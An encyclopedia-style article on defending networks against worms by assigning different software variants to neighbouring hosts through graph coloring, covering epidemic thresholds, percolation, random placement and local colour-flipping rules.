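# Assigning software variants to neighboring hosts by graph coloring

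## Worms, software variants and the idea of coloring a network

Assigning software variants by graph coloring is a defense against computer worms and other attacks that spread from machine to machine. An attack that exploits a flaw in one program works only on machines that run that program. If several programs do the same job, an administrator can distribute them so that directly connected machines run different ones. Such an attack then can't spread from an infected machine to its neighbors. Mathematicians have studied the same problem since the nineteenth century as map coloring, in which neighboring regions must get different colors. Security researchers took it up in the early 2000s and have since applied related versions of it to Internet routers and cloud services.

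### Worms and monocultures

A worm is a program that copies itself across a network by exploiting flaws in widely used services. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguish worms from viruses, which infect files and need some user action to spread, though they concede that the distinction is not sharp. A host is any device on the network.

In July 2001, the Code Red worm attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server, through a flaw that a security company had published a month before. Each infected server ran 99 threads that generated random Internet addresses and tried the same exploit on every one. Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues report in *Surviving Internet Catastrophes* that the worm infected over 360,000 hosts in 14 hours.

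A single equation describes the outbreak fairly well. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, let $a$ stand for the share of vulnerable hosts that the worm has already infected, and $K$ for the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host finds and compromises per hour at the start. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K\,a\,(1-a).$$

Infections grow in proportion to the number of hosts already infected, and the factor $(1-a)$ accounts for the growing share of attempts that reach hosts that already have the worm. For Code Red, the fit gave $K$ of about 1.8, so early infections doubled roughly every 23 minutes.

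$K$ depends on how fast the worm probes and how common vulnerable hosts are. A worm that probes 10 addresses a second tries 36,000 an hour. If 300,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belong to vulnerable hosts, about 2.5 of those tries succeed. Staniford and colleagues simulated this worm and fitted a $K$ of 2.6. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the number of hosts that run the flawed program. A worm grows fastest and infects the most hosts in a monoculture, a network in which all or nearly all hosts run the same software.

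Most worms are this narrow. Of the five well-known worms that Junqueira and colleagues list, four attacked a single service each, and all five needed Windows. Code Red II, a separate worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, infected only IIS servers on Windows 2000. On Windows NT, the exploit crashed the machine, so the worm could not spread from it.

### Where variants come from, and why there are so few

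A variant is one of several interchangeable versions of the same software, and $q$ is the number of variants available. Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace the use of variants to the 1970s and N-version programming, in which programmers improve reliability by writing the same program several times, so that one bug does not bring down every copy. They credit Cohen with first using software diversity to defend against attackers, in the 1990s.

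Investigators of the 1988 Morris worm noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley complained that they knew of no security system built on that observation. They argued that computers are far more alike than they have to be. A programming language leaves many details open, such as the exact layout of memory, but compilers settle those details the same way on every machine, and exploits rely on them being the same.

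Their demonstration targeted the buffer overflow, an attack that gives a program more input than it has reserved space for, so that the excess overwrites the program's return address. The attacker has to know the distance from the buffer to that address. Forrest and colleagues changed the compiler gcc to add a random 8 to 64 bytes, in steps of 8, to every stack allocation above 16 bytes. A known exploit against the Linux printing program lpr then failed. In two test programs, the change used almost no extra processor time and about 10–15% more stack space. The demonstration showed that the mechanism works, but with only one exploit against one program, it gave little evidence of how well it would work against others.

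There are several reasons not to rely on a compiler to give every host a unique variant and ignore placement. According to the same paper, randomizing the layout breaks only exploits that depend on the layout. Errors in the program's logic remain in every build, as do setup errors. Forrest and colleagues also expected unique executables for every machine to be expensive to produce, and Junqueira and colleagues add that scrambled code is considerably harder to debug and maintain.

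Against the remaining flaws a defender needs programs that different people wrote, which is the costliest kind of diversity, and in practice has to take what already exists. That is not much:

- Newell, Obenshain and colleagues (2013), in *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes*, had a global cloud network to protect and considered operating systems such as Linux, MacOS and FreeBSD. The work of managing several systems side by side led them to plan for only a small number.
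- Internet providers often buy all their routers from one vendor, according to Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues (2007), in *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure*, because a single product simplifies operation and staff training. A second release from the same vendor is a doubtful second variant, since the two usually share much of their code. Caballero and colleagues therefore want variants from separate code bases, which often means separate vendors.

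Because $q$ was limited to a handful, the open question was where to put the variants. Earlier work had diversified one system at a time. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, took the diverse packages as given and considered the whole network. They tried to prevent a compromised host from using a single attack on its neighbors and, through them, on every other host. Their distributed algorithms treat each package as a color, and they ran them on a network drawn from their institution's e-mail logs. O'Donnell explains the motive in a doctoral dissertation, *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*: business and technical reasons keep the number of equivalent yet distinct packages low, and coloring gets more protection out of the few there are.

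### Coloring six hosts

Suppose an office has six hosts, A to F. A, B and C all exchange files with one another, and so do D, E and F. The only connection between the two groups is from C to D, so there are seven links in total. An attack can pass directly between two hosts that share a link. The hosts and links form the link graph, and two linked hosts are neighbors.

If all six hosts run variant 1, one exploit is enough to compromise the whole office from any starting host. Suppose the administrator now puts variant 2 on half of them.

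| Assignment | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Same-variant links | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monoculture | A B C D E F | – | – | 7 | 6 |
| By group | A B C | D E F | – | 6 | 3 |
| Mixed | A B D | C E F | – | 2 | 2 |
| Three variants | A D | B E | C F | 0 | 1 |

A same-variant link connects two hosts that run the same variant; many papers call it a "monochromatic edge" or "defective edge". A same-variant cluster is a set of hosts connected by such links, so one exploit can reach them all. A host with no same-variant link counts as a cluster of one.

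The "by group" and "mixed" rows use the same software in the same quantities, but a worm for variant 1 that starts at A infects three hosts in the "by group" assignment and two in the mixed one. In the mixed assignment, D runs the vulnerable variant but stays clean because the only path to it from A goes through C, which runs a different variant. Using several variants protects the hosts that lack the flaw, and their placement can also protect some of the hosts that have it.

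No assignment of two variants can do better here, because among three hosts that are all neighbors of one another, at least two must run the same variant. Adding a third variant removes every same-variant link. An assignment with no such links is called a proper coloring.

A proper coloring never needs more than one variant beyond the highest number of neighbors that any host has. Barenboim and Elkin, in *Distributed Graph Coloring*, call finding such a coloring trivial for a central planner. The planner goes through the hosts in any order and gives each one a variant that none of its neighbors has yet. Three neighbors rule out at most three variants, so a fourth is always free. By this rule, four variants are enough for the office, although three will do.

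Four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ, a theorem that Schmid (2011), in *The Power of Locality*, gives as a standard application of coloring. The theorem also applies to any planar link graph, meaning one that can be drawn on paper without crossing links. Few computer networks have planar link graphs, since even five hosts that can all reach one another force links to cross.

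Finding the smallest number of variants that works for a given network is NP-hard, which Caballero and colleagues give as their reason for using approximate methods. No known procedure solves every case without its running time rising sharply as networks grow. The difficulty begins with three variants; checking whether two suffice is easy, because the planner can start at any host, alternate variants from neighbor to neighbor, and see whether two neighbors end up with the same one.

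A defender with only a few variants often does not need to know the exact minimum number that would let every pair of neighboring hosts run different ones. One more variant than the largest number of neighbors of any host is always enough, but a mail server with 50 neighbors raises that number to 51. The defender usually has to accept some links between hosts running the same variant and keep the clusters formed by those links small.

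### How a worm finds its next host

The office example took the links as given, but in a real network they depend on the worm as much as on the cabling. Two hosts are linked if the worm can spread directly from one to the other.

Code Red scanned addresses at random and could hit any of them. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, point out that inside a corporation almost every machine can open a connection to every other, so the link graph for such a worm is close to complete. On a complete graph, the number of links between hosts running the same variant depends only on each variant's share of the hosts, not on where the variants are placed. Six hosts, for example, have 15 links, and splitting the hosts evenly between two variants always leaves six same-variant links. Four variants in equal shares, assigned in any order, would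 have cut Code Red's reach to a quarter of the hosts and its $K$ from 1.8 to 0.45, so infections would have doubled every hour and a half instead of every 23 minutes.

A target list that the attacker compiles in advance leads to the same complete graph. Code Red II was a partial exception because it aimed seven of every eight probes at addresses numerically near its own, so it spread fastest where many vulnerable hosts had nearby addresses. Against a worm like that, mixing variants within each block of addresses would presumably help a little.

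Other worms, which Weaver and colleagues call topological, find their next targets in information on the host they have just infected. The Morris worm used the lists of known machines that it found on each victim, because the Internet of 1988 was so sparsely populated that random guesses would have hit almost nothing. E-mail worms collect addresses, and a worm in a peer-to-peer program could use the list of peers. Staniford and colleagues thought such programs were especially exposed, since one implementation probably dominates each network. Newell and colleagues note that broadcast range limits the links between wireless devices. All these link graphs are far from complete, so it matters which host runs which software variant.

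Two graphs of e-mail contacts can differ a great deal. Balthrop and colleagues compared a graph of e-mail address books at a large university with a graph of messages that people in a large corporate department exchanged over four months. To stop an epidemic by immunizing the best-connected users first, a defender would have to immunize about 10% of users in the address-book graph and about 87% in the traffic graph. A coloring that suits one of these graphs may suit the other badly, even though both represent e-mail networks.

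Balthrop and colleagues argue that defenses based on a detailed map of the network are unlikely to work in general, which counts against the whole approach. Attackers choose how a worm spreads, so they can change the link graph after the defender has planned for it. Nimda, in September 2001, used about five routes at once, including e-mail, shared folders and direct attacks on web servers. Balthrop and colleagues prefer throttling, a cap on how many new machines a host may contact per second. Nimda tried about 400 new web servers per second, while a normal machine contacts one or fewer, so a cap of one would have slowed it 400-fold.

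The objection is sound, but a defender who has mapped the wrong links loses only the benefit of placement. The result is then the same as for the complete graph, where the worm infects every host that runs the flawed variant and none of the others. An attacker also cannot change links that are set by radio range, at least where the devices have no other connection. Throttling is weak against topological worms, where placement is strong, because such a worm contacts only a few machines that its host already deals with. Weaver and colleagues warn that this traffic may look normal when viewed locally.

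Worms that follow links are common again. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, describes one that began on August 4, 2026 with a single maintainer's account on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. The worm steals publishing credentials from developers' machines and uses them to poison more packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It soon poisoned more than 430. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, counts it as one of several that year. ChainDrop's link graph is sparse, since each stolen credential opens only certain packages. Coloring helps when variants differ in what the attack exploits. But ChainDrop exploits trust between accounts and doesn't need a flaw in a particular product, so running a different operating system on every second machine would probably have done little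 against it.

Scanning is also still in use, and some attackers now have more than one exploit. Fortinet's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) describes malware, active since July 2026, that attacks ten known flaws in devices from Alcatel, NETGEAR, Tenda, D-Link and other makers. If an attacker has working exploits for two variants, those variants count as a single color, but placement can still provide some protection. In the office with three variants, a worm that starts at A with exploits for variants 1 and 2 will also infect B, but C still blocks the way to D and E.

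## Measuring an assignment, with random placement as the baseline

An administrator needs a number to compare assignments by. The simplest is $q$, the number of variants. In a doctoral thesis, Jackson (2017) objects that this count ignores how many hosts run each variant. Ecologists have the same problem with species and use the Shannon index, $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is here the share of hosts that run variant $i$. The index is highest when all shares are equal, but it ignores which hosts are linked. In the six-host office, the "by group" and "mixed" assignments both score 0.69, although a worm gets further in the "by group" assignment.

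### Same-variant links and clusters

The fraction of same-variant links depends on placement. It is the number of same-variant links divided by the total number of links, so it runs from 0 for a proper coloring to 1 for a monoculture. *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring* (Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues, 2018) uses it together with the size of the largest same-variant cluster. The fraction is easier to work with because each host can count its own same-variant links by asking its neighbors, while finding the clusters requires a map of the whole network. But Garcia-Lebron and colleagues warn that a large cluster can remain even when the fraction is close to zero.

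A network might have 100 hosts, 1,000 links and four variants, each on 25 hosts. If the hosts of each variant form a tree, meaning a cluster without loops, each tree has 24 links, so 96 of the 1,000 links, or 9.6%, are same-variant. If the hosts of each variant instead form five separate groups of five, with all five hosts in a group linked to one another, each of the 20 groups has 10 links, so 200 links, or 20%, are same-variant. Judged by same-variant links, the trees are about twice as good, but a worm infects 25 hosts in a tree and only five in a group.

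This happens because a worm needs only one route to each host. Four links are enough to reach every host in a group of five, and the other six don't let the worm reach any more hosts.

The size of the largest cluster can mislead too, since it describes only the worst case. Suppose one variant's hosts formed a cluster of 25 and the other three variants had no same-variant links. The largest cluster would still be 25, but a worm that starts at a random host, with an exploit for whatever that host runs, would infect 7 hosts on average instead of 25. This average is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of hosts. O'Donnell also counted clusters, but that count is easy to misread because twenty clusters in this network could be the twenty groups of five, or three clusters of 25 and seventeen small ones.

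### The epidemic threshold

Cluster sizes show how far a worm can get if it crosses every same-variant link and nobody cleans up. The epidemic threshold takes cleaning into account. Suppose an infected host infects each same-variant neighbor at rate $\beta$, and administrators clean infected hosts at rate $\delta$ without closing the flaw, so that a host can catch the worm again. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible. Let $x_i$ be the probability that host $i$ is infected, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if hosts $i$ and $j$ share a same-variant link and 0 if they don't. While infections are rare,

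$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \beta \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j - \delta\,x_i .$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ make up the adjacency matrix, restricted here to same-variant links. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is roughly the factor by which the number of routes along those links grows with each further step. The fastest-growing pattern of infection grows at the rate $\beta\lambda_1 - \delta$, so an outbreak shrinks whenever

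$$\frac{\beta}{\delta} < \frac{1}{\lambda_1}.$$

The right-hand side is the epidemic threshold, and a higher threshold means a safer network. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues derive this condition in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) by asking whether an infection-free network returns to that state after a few hosts catch the worm. In *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), Castellano and Pastor-Satorras credit the rule to 2003 work by Wang and others.

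No same-variant link crosses from one cluster to another, so the eigenvalue for the whole network is that of its worst cluster. If every host in a cluster has $d$ same-variant neighbors, the eigenvalue is $d$. For a star, a hub with $k$ neighbors that have no other links, it is $\sqrt{k}$. Two kinds of tree, a chain and a star, therefore get very different thresholds in the network of 100 hosts:

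| Links among each variant's 25 hosts | Same-variant links | Largest cluster | Largest eigenvalue | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 9.6% | 25 | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| One star | 9.6% | 25 | 4.90 | 0.20 |
| Five groups of five | 20% | 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

If a worm crosses a given link once every ten days on average, and administrators clean an infected host after three days, the ratio $\beta/\delta$ is 0.3. By the threshold rule, this worm dies out in the chain but persists in the star and in the groups of five.

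Clusters this small don't really follow the rule, which is exact only for infinitely large networks. In a group of five, an outbreak that starts with one host lasts about six and a half days on average and can't leave the group. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras point out that every outbreak in a finite network ends eventually. Below the threshold, its expected duration grows only with the logarithm of the number of hosts, while above the threshold it grows exponentially with some power of that number. The threshold is therefore informative about large clusters but is of little use for judging an assignment that has already broken the network into small ones.

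Whether cleaned hosts can be reinfected also matters. In March 2007 a worm called Viking.gt spread through about 1,000 servers and 11,000 office computers at a Norwegian bank, and for a time infected machines reinfected the ones that staff had just cleaned. But administrators often patch a host when they clean it, which prevents the same worm from infecting it again. Prakash and colleagues hold that the eigenvalue rule covers this case too, but Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found otherwise when they simulated networks with hubs. The eigenvalue rule predicted thresholds between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on network size, while the simulated outbreaks agreed much better with an older formula that gave 0.31. A hub that can be infected only once spreads the worm far less than one that is reinfected repeatedly, so the eigenvalue makes a network with hubs look more fragile than it is when cleaning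 includes patching.

### What random placement gives

Random placement is the natural baseline because it requires no knowledge of the links. Each host draws one of the $q$ variants independently and uniformly at random. Two neighbors draw the same variant with probability $1/q$, so in any link graph, a fraction $1/q$ of the links are same-variant on average. If the variants have unequal shares $p_i$, the expected fraction is $\sum p_i^2$, which rises quickly as one variant becomes dominant. With two variants at 80% and 20%, for example, it is 68%.

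In the network of 100 hosts, random placement of four variants would leave about 250 same-variant links, more than in either the trees or the groups of five. Each host would then have about five same-variant neighbors, enough to join nearly all 25 hosts of a variant into one cluster if the links follow no pattern.

Calculating cluster sizes in general requires a result from physics. A worm that exploits variant 1 can spread only through the hosts running that variant, which are a random sample of the network that includes each host with probability $1/q$. Physicists call this site percolation, and they study the percolation threshold, the density at which such a sample stops forming one large cluster. Much of their work on computer networks concerns routers that fail at random, where the surviving routers correspond to the hosts of one variant. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free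 Networks to Random Failures* questions random failure as a model of real Internet outages, since people repair routers, but recommends it for judging how well a randomly scattered subpopulation of a network stays connected, which is how it is used here.

The condition for large clusters to vanish follows from counting how many hosts the worm infects at each step:

1. Follow a link at random to the host at its end. A host with 50 neighbors is 50 times as likely to be there as a host with one. The host at the end therefore has on average $\kappa = \langle k^2\rangle / \langle k\rangle$ neighbors, where $\langle k\rangle$ is the mean number of neighbors per host and $\langle k^2\rangle$ the mean of its square.
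2. One of those neighbors is the host that the worm came from, which leaves $\kappa - 1$ possible new victims.
3. Each of them runs the vulnerable variant with probability $1/q$, so an infected host infects $(\kappa-1)/q$ others on average. Above 1, the infection can spread to a sizable share of the variant's hosts. Below 1, it soon runs out.

Large clusters therefore vanish only when

$$q > \kappa - 1 .$$

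Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived the equivalent condition for failing routers in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*. The condition assumes that hosts link at random and that short loops are rare, which would poorly describe an office where everybody exchanges files with everybody else.

In a random graph, where every pair of hosts has the same chance of a link, $\kappa - 1$ works out to the mean number of neighbors. A random graph with 15 neighbors per host thus needs more than 15 variants. With fewer, a share $S$ of each variant's hosts belongs to one large cluster, and $S = 1 - e^{-cS}$, where $c = 15/q$ is the mean number of same-variant neighbors. For 1,000 hosts this gives approximately:

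| Variants | Same-variant links | Same-variant neighbors per host | Hosts per variant | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 5 | 333 | 331 |
| 5 | 20% | 3 | 200 | 188 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.5 | 100 | 58 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.75 | 50 | small |

With three to five variants, which is about what a defender can hope for, random placement protects almost none of the hosts that have the flaw. Nearly all the benefit comes from having fewer vulnerable hosts, which the defender would also get on a complete graph. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues simulated a random graph of exactly this size and density. With ten variants, a rule by which hosts react to their neighbors' variants left almost no same-variant links, while random placement leaves about 750. Random placement also does nothing to keep the surviving hosts connected, and Newell and colleagues found that it was often worse in this respect than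 using a single good variant everywhere.

The requirement of 15 variants applies if the worm crosses every same-variant link it finds. *Network robustness and fragility*, by Callaway, Newman and colleagues, also solves the case in which only some links transmit. If the worm crosses a given link with probability $T$ before administrators clean and patch the infected host, the condition becomes $q > T(\kappa - 1)$. In the earlier example, the worm takes ten days per link and cleaning takes three days, so $T$ is about 0.23. Four randomly placed variants would then be enough for the random graph with 15 neighbors per host. For a worm that spreads in minutes, $T$ is close to 1 and patching hardly reduces the number of variants needed.

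### Why hubs make random placement weak

A few hubs can raise $\kappa$ a lot because it depends on the square of each host's number of neighbors. Suppose a network has 100,000 hosts, of which 99,000 have 10 neighbors and 1,000 are hubs with 300. The mean is 12.9 neighbors, fewer than in the random graph above. But $\langle k^2\rangle$ is 999, so $\kappa$ is about 77.4, and random placement would need 77 variants to break up the large clusters.

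Many real networks have hubs of widely varying size. In a common model, the power law, the number of hosts with $k$ neighbors falls off as $k^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 3, $\kappa$ approaches a fixed value as the network grows. Cohen and colleagues simulated networks with an exponent of 3.5, and the large cluster broke up after about half the nodes had failed, so a little more than two variants would be enough. If $\alpha$ is below 3, $\kappa$ keeps growing with the largest hub. For the Internet's routers, they assumed an exponent of about 2.5 and more than a million nodes, which puts $\kappa$ at around 100. More than 99% of the nodes would have to fail before the network fell apart, so random placement would need about 100 variants. According to the review *Network resilience* (2020), in the limit of infinite size such a network falls apart only when every node is removed, so no fixed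 number of variants would be enough.

The figure of 100 variants is uncertain. Callaway and colleagues used the same exponent, but with a cutoff that makes hosts with much more than 100 neighbors rare, and put the critical share at 0.17, which corresponds to about six variants. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* also finds the Internet less resilient than Cohen and colleagues had estimated. In *Resilience of Complex Networks to Random Breakdown*, Paul, Sreenivasan and Stanley simulated power-law networks and networks whose hosts have only two possible numbers of neighbors, and the results departed from the formula. For an administrator, $\kappa$ is more useful as a warning about hubs than as an exact count of the variants needed.

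Hubs also keep the epidemic threshold low. Under random placement, a hub with $k$ neighbors shares its variant with about $k/q$ of them. With ten variants, a mail server with 300 neighbors can infect about 30 of them directly. The hub and those neighbors form a star, so the largest eigenvalue is at least $\sqrt{k/q}$. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras showed that such a star can sustain an outbreak by itself when $\beta/\delta$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{k/q}$. The hub infects its neighbors, administrators clean the hub, and one of the neighbors infects it again. Meanwhile, the neighbors spread the worm to the rest of the network.

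Random placement therefore raises the threshold much less in a network with hubs than in one without. If all hosts have about the same number of neighbors, and that number is large, $q$ variants divide the eigenvalue by roughly $q$ and multiply the threshold by the same factor. Where the largest hub sets the threshold, they raise it by a factor of only $\sqrt{q}$, so four variants double it instead of quadrupling it. If the administrator instead gives none of the hub's neighbors the hub's variant, the star disappears.

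Castellano and Pastor-Satorras assume fixed links, and they expect hubs to matter less where contacts change quickly. A tightly linked core, rather than a hub, can also set the threshold. *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (2017) compares predictions with simulated outbreaks on real networks. The better prediction of the largest eigenvalue uses either the square root of the largest hub's neighbor count or the average number of neighbors inside the network's most tightly linked core, whichever is larger.

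O'Donnell and Sethu (2005), in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation*, used the epidemic threshold to compare random placement with assignment by algorithm. They knew of no earlier quantitative study of how diversity affects the spread of a worm. They tested a random graph and a real map of connections in the IPv6 part of the Internet, taken from BGP, the protocol that Internet providers use to exchange routes. Random placement raised the threshold, and assignment by algorithm raised it further. This supports assignment by algorithm on the measure most sensitive to hubs, but it doesn't show how many hosts a worm would reach. In his dissertation, O'Donnell used the same IPv6 map and nine months of e-mail traffic, and reported same-variant links and the number of clusters as well as the threshold. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* later used the threshold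 to test optimized assignments in a simulated SIS outbreak.

### Random placement with protected hubs

*Diversity Reduces the Impact of Malware* (Hole, 2015) proposes keeping random placement and dealing with the hubs separately. Administrators harden the hubs by removing programs they don't need, patching them constantly and putting firewalls in front of them. The other hosts then form a network without hubs, for which a few randomly placed variants may be enough. In the example with 100,000 hosts, excluding the 1,000 hubs lowers $\kappa - 1$ from 76.4 to 6.9, which reduces the number of variants needed from 77 to 7.

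Hole illustrates the idea on an artificial network of 300 hosts. In a monoculture, one infected host is enough to infect all 300. Hole also shows a run with two variants placed at random and eight hubs immune. In that run, two worms, one for each variant, infected three hosts in total.

An administrator may not know which hosts are the hubs. Hole proposes picking hosts at random and protecting one neighbor of each, chosen among those with the same variant. This works because links lead to hubs far more often than to other hosts, which is also why $\kappa$ is large. The test network had seven variants and 10,670 hosts, one of which had 2,312 neighbors. Protecting neighbors of 4% of the hosts this way covered most of the hubs. Outbreaks that began at 140 hosts, 20 for each variant, died out after a few hundred time steps.

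Hole placed variants at random on a real e-mail network of 1,133 addresses, none with more than 71 neighbors, and left the hubs unprotected. One worm for each variant started at a random address. With ten variants, the worms infected 8% of the addresses, or about nine per worm. With 16 variants, they infected 4%, or about three per worm. Ten was the minimum under Hole's formula, which requires at least $\kappa/2$ variants. The formula leaves out the chance variation in how many same-variant neighbors each host has. The condition from Cohen and colleagues includes this variation and would require about 18 variants.

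The number of hubs that need protection depends heavily on the network. Callaway and colleagues calculated that in a power-law network with an exponent of 2.7, removing the best-connected 1% of nodes destroys the large cluster even in a monoculture. That 1% includes every node with more than ten neighbors. In the corporate e-mail traffic that Balthrop and colleagues studied, the group to protect would have included most users.

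Prakash and colleagues warn that a list of hubs misses hosts that have few neighbors but bridge two tightly linked groups, and that immunizing such a bridge can do a lot to lower the eigenvalue. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) describes hubs as super-spreaders but also points to gateways between communities, through which malware that has stayed in one group for some time can suddenly jump to others. Immunizing a hub is also difficult in practice, because nobody can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Firewalls and fewer running programs reduce the risk, but a hub that has to accept mail from 300 hosts remains open to an exploit that arrives by mail.

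Hole gives two reasons for preferring random placement to coloring. Coloring needs a central planner, which would not scale to millions of hosts, and it needs a known link graph, but real link graphs are often unknown and keep changing. The point about the link graph holds wherever the links are unknown, because random placement doesn't rely on a map of them that could be wrong. The point about scale is weaker, because a host can find out which variants its neighbors run without a planner, and switch if too many of them run its own.

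## Coloring by local rules

Under a local rule, each host chooses its own variant based on what its neighbors report. This requires no map of the network, and adding a million hosts elsewhere doesn't increase an existing host's work. But the hosts may settle on an assignment that a planner with a map could improve, and each host has to trust its neighbors' reports.

### Random choice, color flipping and hybrids

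In their 2004 paper, O'Donnell and Sethu compare several rules of this kind. With random choice, each host draws a variant and keeps it. This is simply random placement, and it requires no messages at all. Color flipping begins with the same draw and then corrects it:

1. Each host draws one of the $q$ variants at random.
2. At some later moment, a host asks its neighbors which variants they run and counts how many run each one.
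3. If another variant is less common among the neighbors than the host's own, the host switches to the least common one.
4. The other hosts take their turns in any order, and the process continues until no switch would help.

Hybrids combine several strategies in one network. A hybrid could, for example, let some hosts flip while others keep their first draw.

Color flipping works from any starting assignment, even a monoculture. Suppose all six hosts in the office run variant 1 when variant 2 becomes available. The hosts check their neighbors in order from A to F, then start again at A.

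| Switch | Neighbors on the old variant | Neighbors on the new variant | Same-variant links left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 7 |
| A to variant 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| C to variant 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D to variant 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C back to variant 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Two same-variant links are the fewest possible with two variants in this office, so the hosts have reached an optimal assignment without a planner. C had to switch twice because D's move undid part of the gain from C's first switch.

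In simulations on the graph of e-mail traffic at Drexel University, O'Donnell and Sethu examined both the quality of each assignment and how well each rule holds up when an attacker interferes with the coloring. The hybrids withstood this interference better than any single strategy.

### What switching guarantees

Let $M$ be the number of same-variant links and $m$ the number of all links. Suppose a host shares its variant with $s$ neighbors and switches to a variant that only $t$ of them run, where $t$ is smaller than $s$. The switch affects only the host's own links, so $M$ falls by $s - t$, which is at least 1. Since $M$ starts at $m$ or lower and can't drop below zero, the process stops after at most $m$ switches. If the $q$ variants are initially assigned at random, $M$ starts at about $m/q$, so a network with 7,500 links and ten variants needs at most about 750 switches, less than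 one per host if there are 1,000 hosts.

The stopping point also limits how many same-variant neighbors a host can have. A host with $k$ neighbors has $k/q$ of them per variant on average, so the least common variant appears on $k/q$ neighbors or fewer. If the host's own variant were more common than that, the host could still improve by switching. When the process has stopped, the number of same-variant neighbors $s$ therefore satisfies

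$$s \le \left\lfloor \frac{k}{q} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Rounding down means that a host with fewer than $q$ neighbors ends up with no same-variant links. If $q$ is larger than the highest number of neighbors in the network, the result is therefore a proper coloring, with no more variants than the planner's simple rule requires. If every host has fewer than $2q$ neighbors, each keeps at most one same-variant neighbor, and no cluster can contain more than two hosts. Four variants achieve this in any network where no host has more than seven neighbors. Hosts with $2q$ or more neighbors can keep two same-variant neighbors, which is enough to form a chain of any length that a worm can follow from end to end.

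Adding up the limits for all hosts counts each same-variant link twice and each ordinary link twice as well, so

$$M \le \frac{m}{q}.$$

Random placement also gives this number on average, so in the worst case switching leaves as many same-variant links as an average random draw. This happens in a ring of four hosts that run A, A, B and B, where half the links are same-variant and no host can reduce its number of same-variant neighbors by switching.

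The guarantee is still somewhat useful because it applies to each host in every run. With ten variants, an unlucky random draw can give a mail server with 300 neighbors the same variant as 40 of them, while color flipping never leaves it with more than 30 same-variant neighbors. The largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix of same-variant links can't exceed the highest number of same-variant neighbors of any host, so the epidemic threshold is at least $q$ divided by the highest number of neighbors in the network. If the mail server has the most neighbors, this lower bound is only 1/30.

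Typical results are much better than the worst case because random assignment spreads the variants unevenly among a host's neighbors. If each host gets one of five variants at random, a host with 15 neighbors shares its variant with three of them on average, which is also the most the guarantee allows. But the least common variant among those neighbors appears on only about 1.2 of them on average, and the host can switch to it. Its neighbors then make similar switches, which further reduce the number that share its variant.

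A defective coloring is an assignment that limits how many of each host's neighbors run the same variant as that host. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues compare their switching rule with the best distributed method they knew of for producing such colorings, which caps this number at the most neighbors any host has, divided by $q$. In their simulations, the switching rule usually stayed far below this cap. The argument about falling counts also appears in game theory. *A Diversity-based Substation Cyber Defense Strategy utilizing Coloring Games* (2018) uses coloring games to assign software in electrical substations.

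### Switching on ties

The rule so far lets a host switch variants only if switching strictly lowers its number of same-variant links. This can leave the hosts stuck on an assignment that two switches would repair. Suppose six hosts form a ring and run, in order, A, A, B, B, A and B. Hosts 1 and 2 share a variant, as do hosts 3 and 4. Each of these four hosts has one neighbor on A and one on B, so switching would not lower that number. Hosts 5 and 6 have no same-variant links. No host switches, although a ring of six has a proper coloring with two variants.

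If host 2 switches anyway, the ring runs A, B, B, B, A, B. It still has two same-variant links, but both now involve host 3. Host 3 then switches to A, which removes both links and leaves the ring as A, B, A, B, A, B.

In a two-variant ring, when a tied host switches variants, a same-variant link moves one place along the ring. When two such links meet at a host, that host's next switch eliminates both. The hosts have no information about which direction to move the links, so the links meet partly by chance. If one randomly picked host checks at a time, and a tied host chooses its variant by coin flip, the ring needs 24 checks on average to reach a proper coloring. The hosts make about eight switches in that time, while a planner would make two.

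Switching on ties never raises the number of same-variant links, but it removes the guarantee that the process stops. A ring of seven hosts has no proper coloring with two variants, so one same-variant link always remains and keeps moving around the ring. To avoid repeated reinstallation, hosts could run the process on planned variants and install them only once the number of same-variant links has stopped falling.

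### Hosts that act at the same time

The proof assumes that no two neighbors switch at the same time. If all hosts in a ring of six run A and check at the same moment, each finds two neighbors on A and none on B, so all six switch to B. At the next check, all six switch back. Waiting for a random time before each check makes simultaneous switches unlikely, and a host could also lock its neighbors' choices while it switches.

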